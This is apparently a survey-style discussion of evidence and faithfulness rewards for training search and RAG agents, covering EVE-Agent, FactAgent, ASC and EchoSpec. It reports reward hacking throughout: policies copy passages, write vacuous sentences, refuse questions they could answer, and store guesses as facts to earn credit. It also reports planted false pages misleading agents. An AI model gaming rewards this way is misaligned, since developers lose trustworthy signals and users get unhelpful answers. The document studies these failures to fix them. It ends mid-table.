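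Arai and Ichikawa (2026), in *EVE-Agent*, use a similar difference in self-play. The proposer has to supply a question, an answer and a verbatim span of text from a source. The span's reward is the accuracy it adds:

evidence reward = solver's accuracy with the span − solver's accuracy without it

EVE-Agent has no outside reference answers, so it can only measure accuracy as agreement with the proposer's answer. If that answer is wrong, a span that leads the solver to it still gets a high reward. R-Search and s3 avoid this problem when their reference answers are right.

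The rest of the training is the same as in earlier self-play, so a comparison with earlier agents should mostly isolate the effect of the evidence reward. Arai and Ichikawa report that EVE-Agent gives substantially more answers that are both correct and grounded in evidence. That measure is close to what the method rewards, so the result is less surprising than a gain in plain accuracy would be. A more practical benefit is that every training question comes with a quotation, so a person can check it.

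### One question, four pieces of evidence

An invented question shows how these rewards differ: in which city was the architect of the Harrow Street Library born? The architect was Edith Marlow, and the reference answer is "Leeds". A frozen model answers correctly 5% of the time with no evidence and 15% with ordinary retrieval. To keep the comparison simple, suppose EVE-Agent's solver has the same success rates and the proposer stored the right answer.

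The agent might submit any of these as evidence:

- **Full chain:** "Edith Marlow designed the Harrow Street Library. Marlow was born in Leeds."
- **Bare answer:** "born in Leeds"
- **First step:** "Edith Marlow designed the Harrow Street Library."
- **City list:** "Leeds, York, Hull and Bradford"

| Evidence | Reader's success rate | SIGHT, if the final answer is wrong | R-Search | s3 | EVE-Agent |
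|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bare answer | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| First step | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| City list | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The bare answer scores well under all four. It doesn't mention Marlow or the library, so it isn't evidence that the architect was born in Leeds, but a model shown it and asked for a city will naturally reply "Leeds". Subtracting a baseline doesn't help because the model didn't know the answer beforehand. EVE-Agent requires the span to be verbatim, which would exclude an invented sentence such as "The answer is Leeds" but would allow "born in Leeds", which the agent can copy from a real page.

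This trick works only if the agent knows or guesses the right answer. With an outside reference answer, the evidence reward then becomes a second reward for the answer, so an agent that answers from memory is rewarded twice. This undermines the goal of discouraging answers from memory, but it doesn't reward wrong answers. In EVE-Agent, the trick could earn a reward for a wrong answer, because the proposer supplies both the answer and the span that reveals it.

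Only SIGHT gives the city list the full reward. The others give it a much smaller one because the reader still has to choose a city.

The first step earns almost nothing from any of these rewards, even though an agent that has identified Marlow needs only one more search. All four measure whether the evidence leads to the final answer, so they don't help much when every rollout in a group finds only part of the chain.

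Subtracting a baseline is most useful when the frozen model can already answer correctly without evidence. Now suppose that the library is famous and the model answers correctly 90% of the time on its own. R-Search would give a reward of about 0.90 even for an irrelevant passage, provided the passage didn't confuse the model. EVE-Agent would give the full chain only 0.05, because the chain raises accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.95.

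### Checking the source page

A reader that sees the whole source page could tell whether "born in Leeds" refers to Marlow. *EviGraph* (Chen, Mao and Que, 2026) uses a frozen model for this. The agent plans the queries, and the frozen model reads the pages and returns verbatim quotations, each labeled as for or against a claim. The agent then proposes how to add these quotations to its evidence graph, and a fixed program checks that each addition has a valid structure. During the search, the agent receives rewards based on the graph.

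The frozen model picks the quotations, so the agent can't invent one or trim one to fit the answer. But a valid structure doesn't make a quotation relevant. If the reward grows with the number of supported items in the graph, the agent could easily earn it by recording many true but useless facts about the library. Checking a quotation against its source also can't reveal that the source is wrong, so a quotation from an unreliable page that clearly states the wrong birthplace would pass.

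On BrowseComp-Plus, reinforcement learning raised the score of an agent built on Qwen3-8B from 26.9% to 35.9%. This 9-point gain came from the training as a whole, so it can't be attributed to the evidence reward alone. A single agent without separate roles scored 2.7%, which suggests that dividing the work between searching and recording evidence mattered more than the training.

### Credit for each new fact

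The methods that compare answers give little credit for the first step of a chain. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) tries to fix this by estimating the value of each fact from how often it appears in successful rollouts. Its agent, FactAgent, can search, store facts or answer. At each step it sees only the question, its stored facts and the latest search result, so it loses anything from earlier results that it didn't store.

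The method groups facts that mean the same thing across rollouts. If *N* rollouts contain a fact and *S* of those succeed, its utility is

*V* = (*S* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1) − group's success rate

The added constants keep a single lucky success from making a fact look certain to help. The agent's potential is tanh of the summed utilities of its distinct facts, and the reward for storing something new is the change in this potential. Storing a paraphrase of the same fact earns nothing, as long as the grouping recognizes it. The step that stored the fact gets 80% of the reward, and the search that found it gets 20%. Half of each share is added to the corresponding step's advantage.

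Suppose that three of eight rollouts answer the library question correctly, and four store the fact that Marlow designed the library, including all three successful ones. The fact's utility is 3.5/5 − 0.375, or about 0.33. The fourth rollout that stored the fact gets credit for it despite answering incorrectly. If this is the first fact that rollout stored, the step that stored it gains about 0.13, while the wrong answer gives every step in the rollout about −0.77. The credit therefore reduces that step's penalty but doesn't cancel it.

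When every rollout fails, the group's success rate is 0, so there is no such penalty and every stored fact has a positive utility. A fact that only one rollout stored gets 0.5/2, or 0.25, and one that all eight stored gets 0.5/9, or about 0.06. An irrelevant fact that only one rollout stored is therefore worth more than four times as much as Marlow's name if all eight found it. Storing several such facts would increase the reward further, until tanh levels off. When every rollout succeeds, the signs reverse and storing any fact lowers the agent's reward.

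A stored fact that only states the answer can also score well. If the three successful rollouts store "the architect was born in Leeds" and no other rollout does, that fact has a utility of 3.5/4 − 0.375, or 0.5, the highest possible in this group. The formula would give the same value if the agents had guessed it. FactAgent gives no answer reward to a rollout that answers before storing anything, but a rollout can meet that requirement by storing a guess as a fact.

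The method evidently works despite these weaknesses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FactAgent averaged 51.2% exact match on seven datasets, 3.2 points more than the best competing method. Without the rewards for facts, the average fell to 40.5%, and the score on questions that need several facts fell from 45.8% to 31.4%. The average was 45.4% when the search that found the fact received no share of the reward.

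The drop to 40.5% probably overstates what the evidence reward would add to an ordinary search agent. Without that reward, FactAgent did worse than Search-R1, a simpler method that scored 43.2% with the same model and no evidence reward. FactAgent forgets whatever it doesn't store, so unlike an agent that keeps its whole history, it has to learn to store facts. It apparently didn't learn this from the answer reward alone.

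Some direct evidence suggests that the stored facts improved. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* used another model to extract reference facts from the documents supplied with HotpotQA questions. During training, the share of these facts that FactAgent stored rose by nearly 40% from its starting level, while training on answers alone produced no clear increase. The paper also reports that the precision of FactAgent's evidence improved, which matters because an agent could raise the share just by storing more.

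### Paying for evidence only when the answer is right

Many of these tricks earn reward even when the rollout ends in a wrong answer. A gate prevents this by giving credit for evidence only if the final answer is correct. CoEvoKG, a self-play method, gates its bonus for well-supported answers this way. SIGHT does the opposite and gives credit for notes that contain the reference answer only if the final answer is wrong.

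The choice depends on which of the two problems the developer wants to solve. Suppose a group has four rollouts, one for each combination of a right or wrong answer with or without good evidence. The table shows their GRPO advantages if a right answer is worth 1 and good evidence is worth 0.2. In the last row, a right answer earns the 1 only if it comes with good evidence.

| Evidence reward | Right, with evidence | Right, without | Wrong, with evidence | Wrong, without |
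|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Only if the answer is wrong | +0.99 | +0.99 | −0.77 | −1.21 |
| Only if the answer is right | +1.17 | +0.81 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Always | +1.18 | +0.78 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
| Required for a right answer to count | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A bonus for wrong answers, as in SIGHT, can't discourage answers from memory, because it treats all right answers alike. A gated bonus favors well-supported right answers, but an unsupported one still gets +0.81, so training reinforces it. This bonus has more effect when all four answers are right. If only one has evidence, the scores are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, and the unsupported answers get −0.58 each. Without the bonus, the group would produce no update.

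With the gate, the agent loses the feedback on hard questions. If no answer in a group is right, the gated reward is 0 for every rollout, including one that found the right page and misread it.

Requiring evidence before a right answer counts leaves more groups with all-zero scores. If the policy answers correctly 30% of the time, about 6% of eight-rollout groups have no right answer. If only half of the right answers come with evidence that the grader accepts, 15% of rollouts count as right, and about 27% of groups score all zeros. Some of the rejected answers may have had good evidence that the grader failed to recognize.

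CIPO has no gate. It normalizes the evidence and answer scores separately, then gives each turn the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose a rollout has two searches with normalized evidence scores of +1 each, followed by a wrong answer with a score of −1. The advantages of the three turns are +1, 0 and −1, so training reinforces the first search despite the wrong answer. This helps if the search was good, but it does harm if the agent merely restated an irrelevant passage. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the answer reward still curbed the use of irrelevant passages, so a strict gate may not be necessary when the answer reward gives enough signal. The effect is less clear on questions that the policy almost never gets right, where nearly all of the training signal would come from the evidence reward.

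Even a strict gate doesn't establish that the evidence led to the answer. An agent that remembers Marlow's birthplace can answer "Leeds", search for a page that mentions it and copy a sentence into its notes. The answer is right and the quotation is genuine, so the rollout earns the full reward.

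## When the agent copies its evidence

A long answer can reach the right conclusion and still contain claims the agent made up. A faithfulness reward is meant to prevent this by scoring an answer on the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support. A frozen model, the checker, reads each sentence with the passages and estimates the probability that they support it. The checker doesn't need a reference answer, and it doesn't have to determine whether the sentence is true.

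The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that models trained on a faithfulness reward learn to do this, even though they are prompted to answer in their own words. The models use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which here means that they answer from passages supplied with the question and don't search.

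### How copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it is part of a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence's copy share is the fraction of its words that are copied. They call a sentence copied if its copy share is at least half, and authored otherwise.

Suppose that a fraction ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, and that the checker supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. The reward is then

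R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the two support rates stay fixed and s_c is larger than s_a, the reward rises linearly as the agent copies more.

Human labels suggest that copied sentences are more reliable than authored ones. In RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported parts of language models' answers, 12.2% of authored sentences contain errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. This makes s_a 0.878 and s_c 0.981, so R = 0.878 + 0.103ρ. An agent that copies 20% of its sentences would earn about 0.899, and one that copies 80% would earn about 0.960, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. The real gain could be larger, because an agent might learn to copy in place of the sentences it is most likely to get wrong.

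The checker that Pham and colleagues used for the reward also favors copied sentences. On answers from four models before this training, it rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and dataset. When they sampled eight answers to a question and picked the one with the highest reward, the copy share rose for every model and dataset. The checker also favors close paraphrases, accepting 91.4% of the third of authored sentences that were most similar to a passage sentence and 74.8% of the third that were least similar.

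When the agent copies its evidence, the checker is mostly right, because the passages do support the copied sentences. This differs from the failures that Wang and Zhou studied, in which judges accepted wrong answers. The developer wanted the model to become more reliable in what it writes, but the reward can rise without that. A supported sentence also may not answer the question.

### What the models learned

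Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. Exact match measures the share of short reference answers that appear in the model's answer. They also tracked vacuous sentences, which the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" when the question is about a song. Figures in the table are percentages, except for word counts. The vacuous share is a percentage of the authored sentences that the checker supports.

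| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

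Plain GRPO pushed the reward almost to its maximum while the answers got much worse. By the end, 81% of answers contained no sentence the agent had written itself, up from 15%. A developer watching only the reward would have missed this decline.

Copying can't account for the whole rise. In the starting model's ASQA answers, the checker accepted about 96% of copied sentences, so copying everything at that rate would give a reward of about 96. To reach 98.9, the policy must also have avoided sentences that the checker might reject, and the drop in answer length from 74 words to 14 fits this. Shorter answers can also hold fewer of the reference answers, which probably explains some of the fall in exact match.

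After plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B had a copy share of only 4.6%, but it exploited the reward in a different way, by writing vague sentences. The most common were "A film was made" and "A song was released". Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match 0.5, so a developer who monitored only copying would have missed the problem.

Training with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers ranked by the same reward, also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs whose two answers had almost the same copy share, the copy share rose less, but it still reached 44.9%.

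### Why penalties don't solve it

On Qwen3.5-9B, a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. On the two Llama models in the study, copying increased even with the penalty.

Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger KL penalty wouldn't fix this. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

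(starting model's probability of *y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / β)

They used a β of 0.04. If copying raises an answer's reward by 0.06, the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds relative to an otherwise similar answer by exp(0.06 / 0.04), or about 4.5. Doubling β lowers this factor to about 2.1, so copying still makes the answer more likely. It also weakens the incentive to produce answers that are genuinely better supported. Training may stop well short of the ideal policy, but the penalty can't change which of the two answers earns the higher reward.

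A copy penalty is more direct. Pham and colleagues subtracted λ times the answer's copy share, where λ was the difference between s_c and s_a in the model's own answers (0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B). According to the formula for *R*, this penalty should cancel the gain from copying.

The copy penalty sharply reduced copying, but the policy ended up refusing 64.5% of the ASQA questions. The reward was still 92.0, so the checker can't have rejected most of the refusals. A one-sentence refusal that the checker accepts earns 1 because it copies nothing. An answer with 85% of its sentences supported and a copy share of 20% earns 0.85 − 0.071 × 0.2, or about 0.84, so refusing was the better option. Many refusals under the penalty were unjustified. Across all four models and all the test datasets combined, a separate judge found that the passages at least partly answered 47% of the questions that policies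 trained with this penalty refused.

On the Llama models the copy penalty caused fewer refusals and mostly shortened the answers. It's hard to predict which shortcut a given model will take, so adding penalties one at a time could turn into a long series of repairs.

### Giving credit to each sentence

Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which grades sentences instead of whole answers. Every sentence has to pass three tests:

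1. Less than half of its words are copied.
2. The checker does not accept it when given only the question.
3. The checker gives it a probability above 0.5 when given the passages.

A sentence that fails any test earns 0. One that passes all three earns

1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5

where *p* is the checker's probability from the third test. A probability of 0.7 earns about 0.49, 0.9 earns about 0.85, and 1 earns the full credit. The policy therefore has a reason to write sentences that the checker is sure about, instead of ones that barely pass.

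The second change is to the advantage. GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. Pham and colleagues examined answers from before training, counting only the sentences that GRPO would have made more or less likely. It would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences, close to the rate for authored sentences that were informative and supported (75.5%), and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

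ASC instead pools the sentences from all the answers to a question, subtracts the mean credit from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers each have two good authored sentences, and the first also has a copied sentence while the second has an unsupported one. Their faithfulness rewards are 1 and 2/3. GRPO gives every sentence in the first answer +1, including the copied one, and every sentence in the second −1, including the two good ones. Under ASC, if the good sentences earn full credit, the credits in each answer are 1, 1 and 0, so the four good sentences get +0.71 and the copied and unsupported ones get −1.41.

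A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever any other sentence earns credit. ASC adds one call to the checker for each authored sentence and needs no additional model.

### How well sentence credit worked

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five datasets, three of which they hadn't used for training. They measured errors with Gemma-4-31B and counted supported sentences with a second checker. They used neither in training. The table gives averages over the five datasets for two of the models. The sentence reward is a simpler method that compares individual sentences, as ASC does, but tests only whether the passages support them. All the trained policies in the table were also trained with the KL penalty.

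| Model | Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Faithfulness reward | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | With copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
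| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Faithfulness reward | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

Across all twenty combinations of model and dataset, ASC cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals fell in every combination. To check the drop in errors on one combination, people read one authored sentence from each model's answer to each of 250 questions, without knowing which model had written it. They found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, against 33.2% for the starting model.

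The error rates of the other methods are hard to compare with this. The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate on Qwen3.5-9B because the policy hardly answers anything. On Llama-3.1-8B, its error rate in the table looks respectable, but exact match on ASQA fell from 35.1% to 28.2%.

The simple sentence reward is a more serious competitor to ASC, with a lower average error rate on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues discount most of its results because they treat a rise of more than 3 percentage points in copying as a shortcut, and its median rise was 3.8. With a 10-point limit, ASC would have had the lowest error rate among policies without a shortcut in 8 of the 20 combinations, instead of 18. When two language models judged whole answers, ASC's beat the sentence reward's only 51.5% and 51.1% of the time, counting ties as half. ASC's clearest advantage is that the model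 writes more supported sentences itself.

Those sentences don't necessarily add much information. On the three datasets with reference answers, ASC's answers covered 46.8% of the key points, up from 45.0% for the starting model. Some of the added sentences probably reword material the model used to copy, and others may be true but irrelevant. None of the three tests measures whether a sentence helps answer the question.

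The copy test also checks only for exact wording, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The models don't seem to have exploited this much. ASC produced fewer near-copies than the starting model in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer of its authored sentences had copy shares just under the limit. A model could still learn to exploit this weakness with longer training.

ASC gives no credit for declining to answer, which is a problem when the passages don't contain the answer. On questions that the starting model had rightly refused, the judge usually preferred the refusal to the ASC-trained model's attempt. A search agent often retrieves useless passages, so a developer would need a separate reward for admitting that the search failed.

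### When copying displaces the answer

Copying does the most damage when the agent never answers the question. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG models with GRPO and a related method, GDPO. The rewards were easily computed, word-based proxies for the qualities that reference-free judges score, and they included credit for overlap between the answer and the passages. Copying is therefore less surprising here than in Pham and colleagues' experiments, where the reward had no term for overlap.

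Nagori then tested the policies on PubMedQA, a dataset of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. Policies trained with the pipeline's own training software averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the model they started from. Only answers that a policy stated itself counted, so that it couldn't get credit for copying an abstract that contained the conclusion. Many policies may not have stated an answer, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that they chose the wrong one more often.

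Across twelve retrained policies, more copying went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.74). If the policies were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.92 to −0.29, so the direction is fairly clear but the strength is not. When a policy stated its answer before the copied text, the output still contained the answer and the copying only added clutter. Repeating the question inside tags didn't reduce accuracy either. A reference-free judge would rate copied outputs as highly faithful whether or not they included an answer, so its score can't distinguish the two.

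A format penalty, a common way to discourage gaming, increased copying. Nagori tested one that levels off, along with a cleaning step, in every combination and with six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the format penalty. Perhaps text from published abstracts rarely breaks formatting rules, so copying it is a safe way to avoid the penalty. The copy penalty had a similar side effect for Qwen3.5-9B, increasing a fault it was not aimed at.

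The copying also occurred every time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so it wasn't a sign that the models had memorized the passages. Nagori saw it in three model families and on a general benchmark as well.

RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating RAG, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the starting model's answers to the same questions. An average that leaves out the missing scores can be very misleading. Suppose that 35% are missing and the rest average 0.95. The true average could then be anything from about 0.62 to 0.97. If such a score served as the reward, the developer would also have to choose a value for unscored answers, and a high value would reward the policy for producing answers that the software can't score.

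### The case for quotation

Readers who check sources may well prefer a quotation to a paraphrase, because they can search for the exact words and don't have to trust the agent's reading of a contract or a drug label. The human labels in RAGTruth also support copying to some extent, since copied sentences had less than a sixth as many errors. Pham and colleagues mention a method by Long and colleagues that trains RAG models to copy more so that they invent less. They also concede that when an application needs verbatim quotation, an ordinary faithfulness reward already produces it.

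Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang studied AI search engines and found that answers with more precise citations tended to copy more from their sources, and that users found these answers less useful. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an answer can be easy to check without being helpful.

Distinguishing quotation that supports an answer from quotation that replaces one resolves much of the disagreement. Take the invented question about where the architect of the Harrow Street Library was born. One agent might write: "The architect was born in Leeds. The library's history page says that 'Edith Marlow, who was born in Leeds, designed the library in 1908.'" Another might only copy a sentence from the same page: "The library opened to the public in 1911 after two years of construction." Both quotations are genuine, and a faithfulness reward would give both agents full marks,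 but only the first quotation helps the reader check an answer.

ASC has the opposite weakness. Two thirds of the words in the first agent's second sentence are quoted, so the sentence fails the copy test and gets the same negative advantage as the useless sentence. This penalty is reasonable if the prompt asks for the model's own words, as in Pham and colleagues' experiments, but it would teach a research agent to stop quoting its sources.

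A developer who wants quotations could have the agent put them in a separate field, similar to how EVE-Agent's proposer supplies a verbatim span with each answer. The copy test would then apply only to the agent's own explanation. Software can check that a quotation appears in the source, but a string match doesn't show whether it is relevant to the question. The answer would need its own grader, preferably with a reference answer. Nagori's finding that answers survive when they come first suggests that the order of the fields may matter too.

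### Faithfulness rewards in search agents

Pham and colleagues fixed the passages in advance, as did Nagori, so applying their findings to agents that choose their own sources is an inference. Such agents differ in ways that could make copying more or less of a problem.

A search agent can look for passages that are easy to quote, or search for its own guess until it finds a page that agrees. It also collects more text, which makes false acceptances more likely. Pham and colleagues' checker splits long passages into chunks and keeps the highest probability it gives to any of them, so each extra chunk adds another chance of accepting an unsupported sentence. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of causing a false acceptance, five chunks would cause one about 5% of the time and a hundred chunks about 63%. Real errors aren't independent, but the risk should still grow as the agent reads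 more.

However, a search agent usually also gets a reward for the correct answer, which neither plain GRPO nor ASC had in these experiments. A policy that copied irrelevant sentences instead of answering would lose that reward. This protection disappears when the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, because GRPO then compares them on faithfulness alone.

The best direct evidence comes from *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study that added a reward for faithful reasoning to the Search-R1 recipe. After each search, a frozen reward model classifies whether the agent's next piece of reasoning draws properly on the retrieved passages or ignores them, contradicts them or adds unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues made this reward model by training Qwen2.5-14B on about 24,000 verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its verdicts matched those of one of the researchers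 on 91 of 100 examples.

A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and faithful reasoning earned only 0.05. Averaged over seven datasets, faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and exact match rose from 0.431 to 0.447. Two reruns with other seeds and a third that did slightly worse scored between 0.442 and 0.446 on exact match, so there is probably a real gain of one or two points. An agent can apparently learn to pay more attention to its evidence without getting worse at answering.

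The gain in faithfulness is less certain because the reward model that trained the agent also measured the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently judged existing search agents, but not this improvement. The share of final answers that appeared in the reasoning just before them is measured without the reward model, and it rose from 0.808 to 0.869 even in the version of the training that didn't reward this.

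Xu and colleagues added the faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the training data, then phased it in. When they applied it from the start, faithfulness reached 0.766 but exact match was only 0.433. They call this reward hacking because they think the agent stopped exploring other ways to reason. The evidence for that is thin, since exact match was no lower than for ordinary Search-R1, and more than half of the shortfall against the phased version comes from Bamboogle, a dataset of only 125 questions. The agent may have found a way to score well with the reward model, or it may have used its evidence more carefully without becoming more accurate. An agent that restated each passage in its reasoning would probably count as faithful, so a measure of copying could help distinguish these explanations, as could an independent judge.

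A poorly chosen reward can make an agent less faithful. A version of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting had about the same exact-match score as the original, but its faithfulness was lower, at 0.363. It often moved straight to another query without discussing what it had just read, and kept searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. The independent judge found the same gap, so the gap isn't an artifact of the reward model.

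*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkers as rewards for a medical RAG agent trained with GRPO. Whether a checker gave a usable training signal depended on how its verdicts were distributed during training, not on its accuracy on a held-out set. If all the rollouts copy their evidence, an accurate checker may give them all the same verdict, which would leave the policy with no incentive to stop copying.

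Another approach is to make the agent declare where its claims come from. *SOAR* (Kuang, 2026) has the agent keep what it found by searching separate from what it remembers, and rewards it for being consistent about the source. This cut evidence fabrication, in which an agent bypasses the search results and makes up a wrong answer, by 74.8%. Accuracy also improved over competing methods, by 7.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 5.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. But less fabrication doesn't rule out more copying, since an agent that only repeats its search results doesn't make anything up.

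## When the agent searches too little or counts one source twice

An agent can report its sources faithfully and still have weak evidence for its answer. It might stop at the first page that states an answer, cite five pages that all repeat the same press release, or run searches that add nothing. If the answer happens to be right, a reward for the final answer gives all of these rollouts full marks.

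### Stopping at the first answer

One HotpotQA question asks when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, and Wikipedia's article on him gives the year as 1887. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight short pages to the search index that all gave the year as 1890. The Search-R1 agent searched once, found three of these pages at the top of its results and answered 1890. The articles on Flannery and Hearst were still in the index, but the agent never looked up Hearst.

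An exact-match reward gives the agent little reason to keep searching once it finds a page that states an answer. In an ordinary training index, such a page is usually right, so another search rarely changes the reward. The problem shows up as short rollouts in which the only support for the answer is a page that states it without explanation.

Yang and colleagues repeated this test on 1,114 questions that each require linking several facts. For each question, a language model wrote a plausible false answer as a bare claim, then paraphrased it up to eight times. The passage supporting the right answer stayed in the index. When an agent had answered a question correctly without the false pages, adding one made it switch to the false answer 29% to 48% of the time, and adding eight made it switch 58% to 66% of the time. These ranges cover Search-R1 and three untrained Qwen2.5 models. The model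 with 32 billion parameters switched about as often as the one with 7 billion.

The number of searches isn't enough to tell whether an agent was wrong to stop. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question with the normal index, and the average fell to about 1.9 with eight added pages, whether those pages gave the true answer or a false one.

False pages work partly by crowding the primary source out of the search results. With one false page in the index, three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model reached the source on 53% to 72% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. With eight, they reached it on 20% to 31%. The table shows the version that Yang and colleagues trained with exact match.

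| | One false page | Eight false pages |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the primary source | 72.0% | 31.2% |
| Switched after reaching it | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Switched without reaching it | 56.8% | 81.9% |

Overall, this agent switched its answer on about 35% of the questions when there was one false page and 67% when there were eight. If only the first row had changed, the figure would have risen to about 47%. So crowding out the source explains part of the rise, but the agent also became more willing to believe a repeated claim when it hadn't found the source.

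Forcing the agent to search more has a limited effect for the same reason. When Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 run at least three searches and hid passages it had already seen, it reached the source on 29.5% of all questions instead of 14.0%. It still switched 55.5% of the time, down from 64.4%. It used some of the extra searches to look up the false answer. The ordinary Search-R1 agent also did this on a question about who wrote a Brandi Carlile song. Phil Hanseroth wrote it, but the false pages named his twin brother, Tim. The agent searched for Tim Hanseroth, learned that he writes songs with Carlile, and took this as confirmation.

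### Why the agent stops saying that it doesn't know

Sometimes the index doesn't contain the answer, and the best response is to abstain. Exact match gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so an abstention can never get a positive advantage in GRPO. A correct guess gets one whenever at least one other rollout in the group isn't correct.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and a prompt that allowed it to abstain. They tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted from the index. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that share fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed.

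The model lost less useful caution than the drop suggests. Every model in this part of the study abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the untrained model must have been refusing many questions it could have researched. Exact match correctly discouraged those refusals, but it also discouraged the justified ones.

### Training an agent to look past repeated claims

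EchoSpec, the training method that Yang and colleagues propose, gives the agent the same question with different versions of the index.

| Change to the index | Correct response |
|---|---|
| None | The original answer |
| Add paraphrases of the primary source | The original answer |
| Add pages that assert a false answer | The original answer |
| Add the same pages with the true answer filled in | The original answer |
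| Edit the primary source to give a different answer | The new answer |
| Remove the primary source | Abstain |

Pages that assert the true answer and pages that assert a false one are worded identically except for the answer, so the agent can't tell which claim is true from the pages' style or number. The edited source discourages the agent from answering from memory.

Training starts with demonstrations from a 32-billion-parameter model, which attempts the questions with a note listing the articles that lead to the answer. Yang and colleagues keep attempts that find the source and answer correctly, and those that abstain after at least three searches when the source is missing. They remove the note and train the smaller policy to imitate the 3,582 attempts that pass their filters.

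The policy then trains with a version of GRPO and this reward:

- 1 for a right answer after retrieving the primary source, or for abstaining when the source is missing
- 0.25 for a right answer without retrieving the source
- 0 for abstaining when the source is available
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

It also gets a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the source and the articles that lead to it, whatever it answers.

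If the policy has found the source and its answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the policy hasn't found the source, a right answer earns only 0.25 and the threshold rises to about 29%. Both thresholds are low, so an agent that follows them will still guess quite freely.

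GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would make the size of the penalty for a wrong answer irrelevant in some groups. If two of six rollouts abstain and the other four are wrong, the abstentions get +1.41 and the wrong answers −0.71, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. When Yang and colleagues kept the division, the policy began abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. EchoSpec therefore drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

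The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. Unlike the earlier table, it counts sources reached as a share of all questions.

| Training | Switched, one false page | Switched, eight false pages | Reached source, eight false pages | Correct, eight false pages | Abstained, source removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
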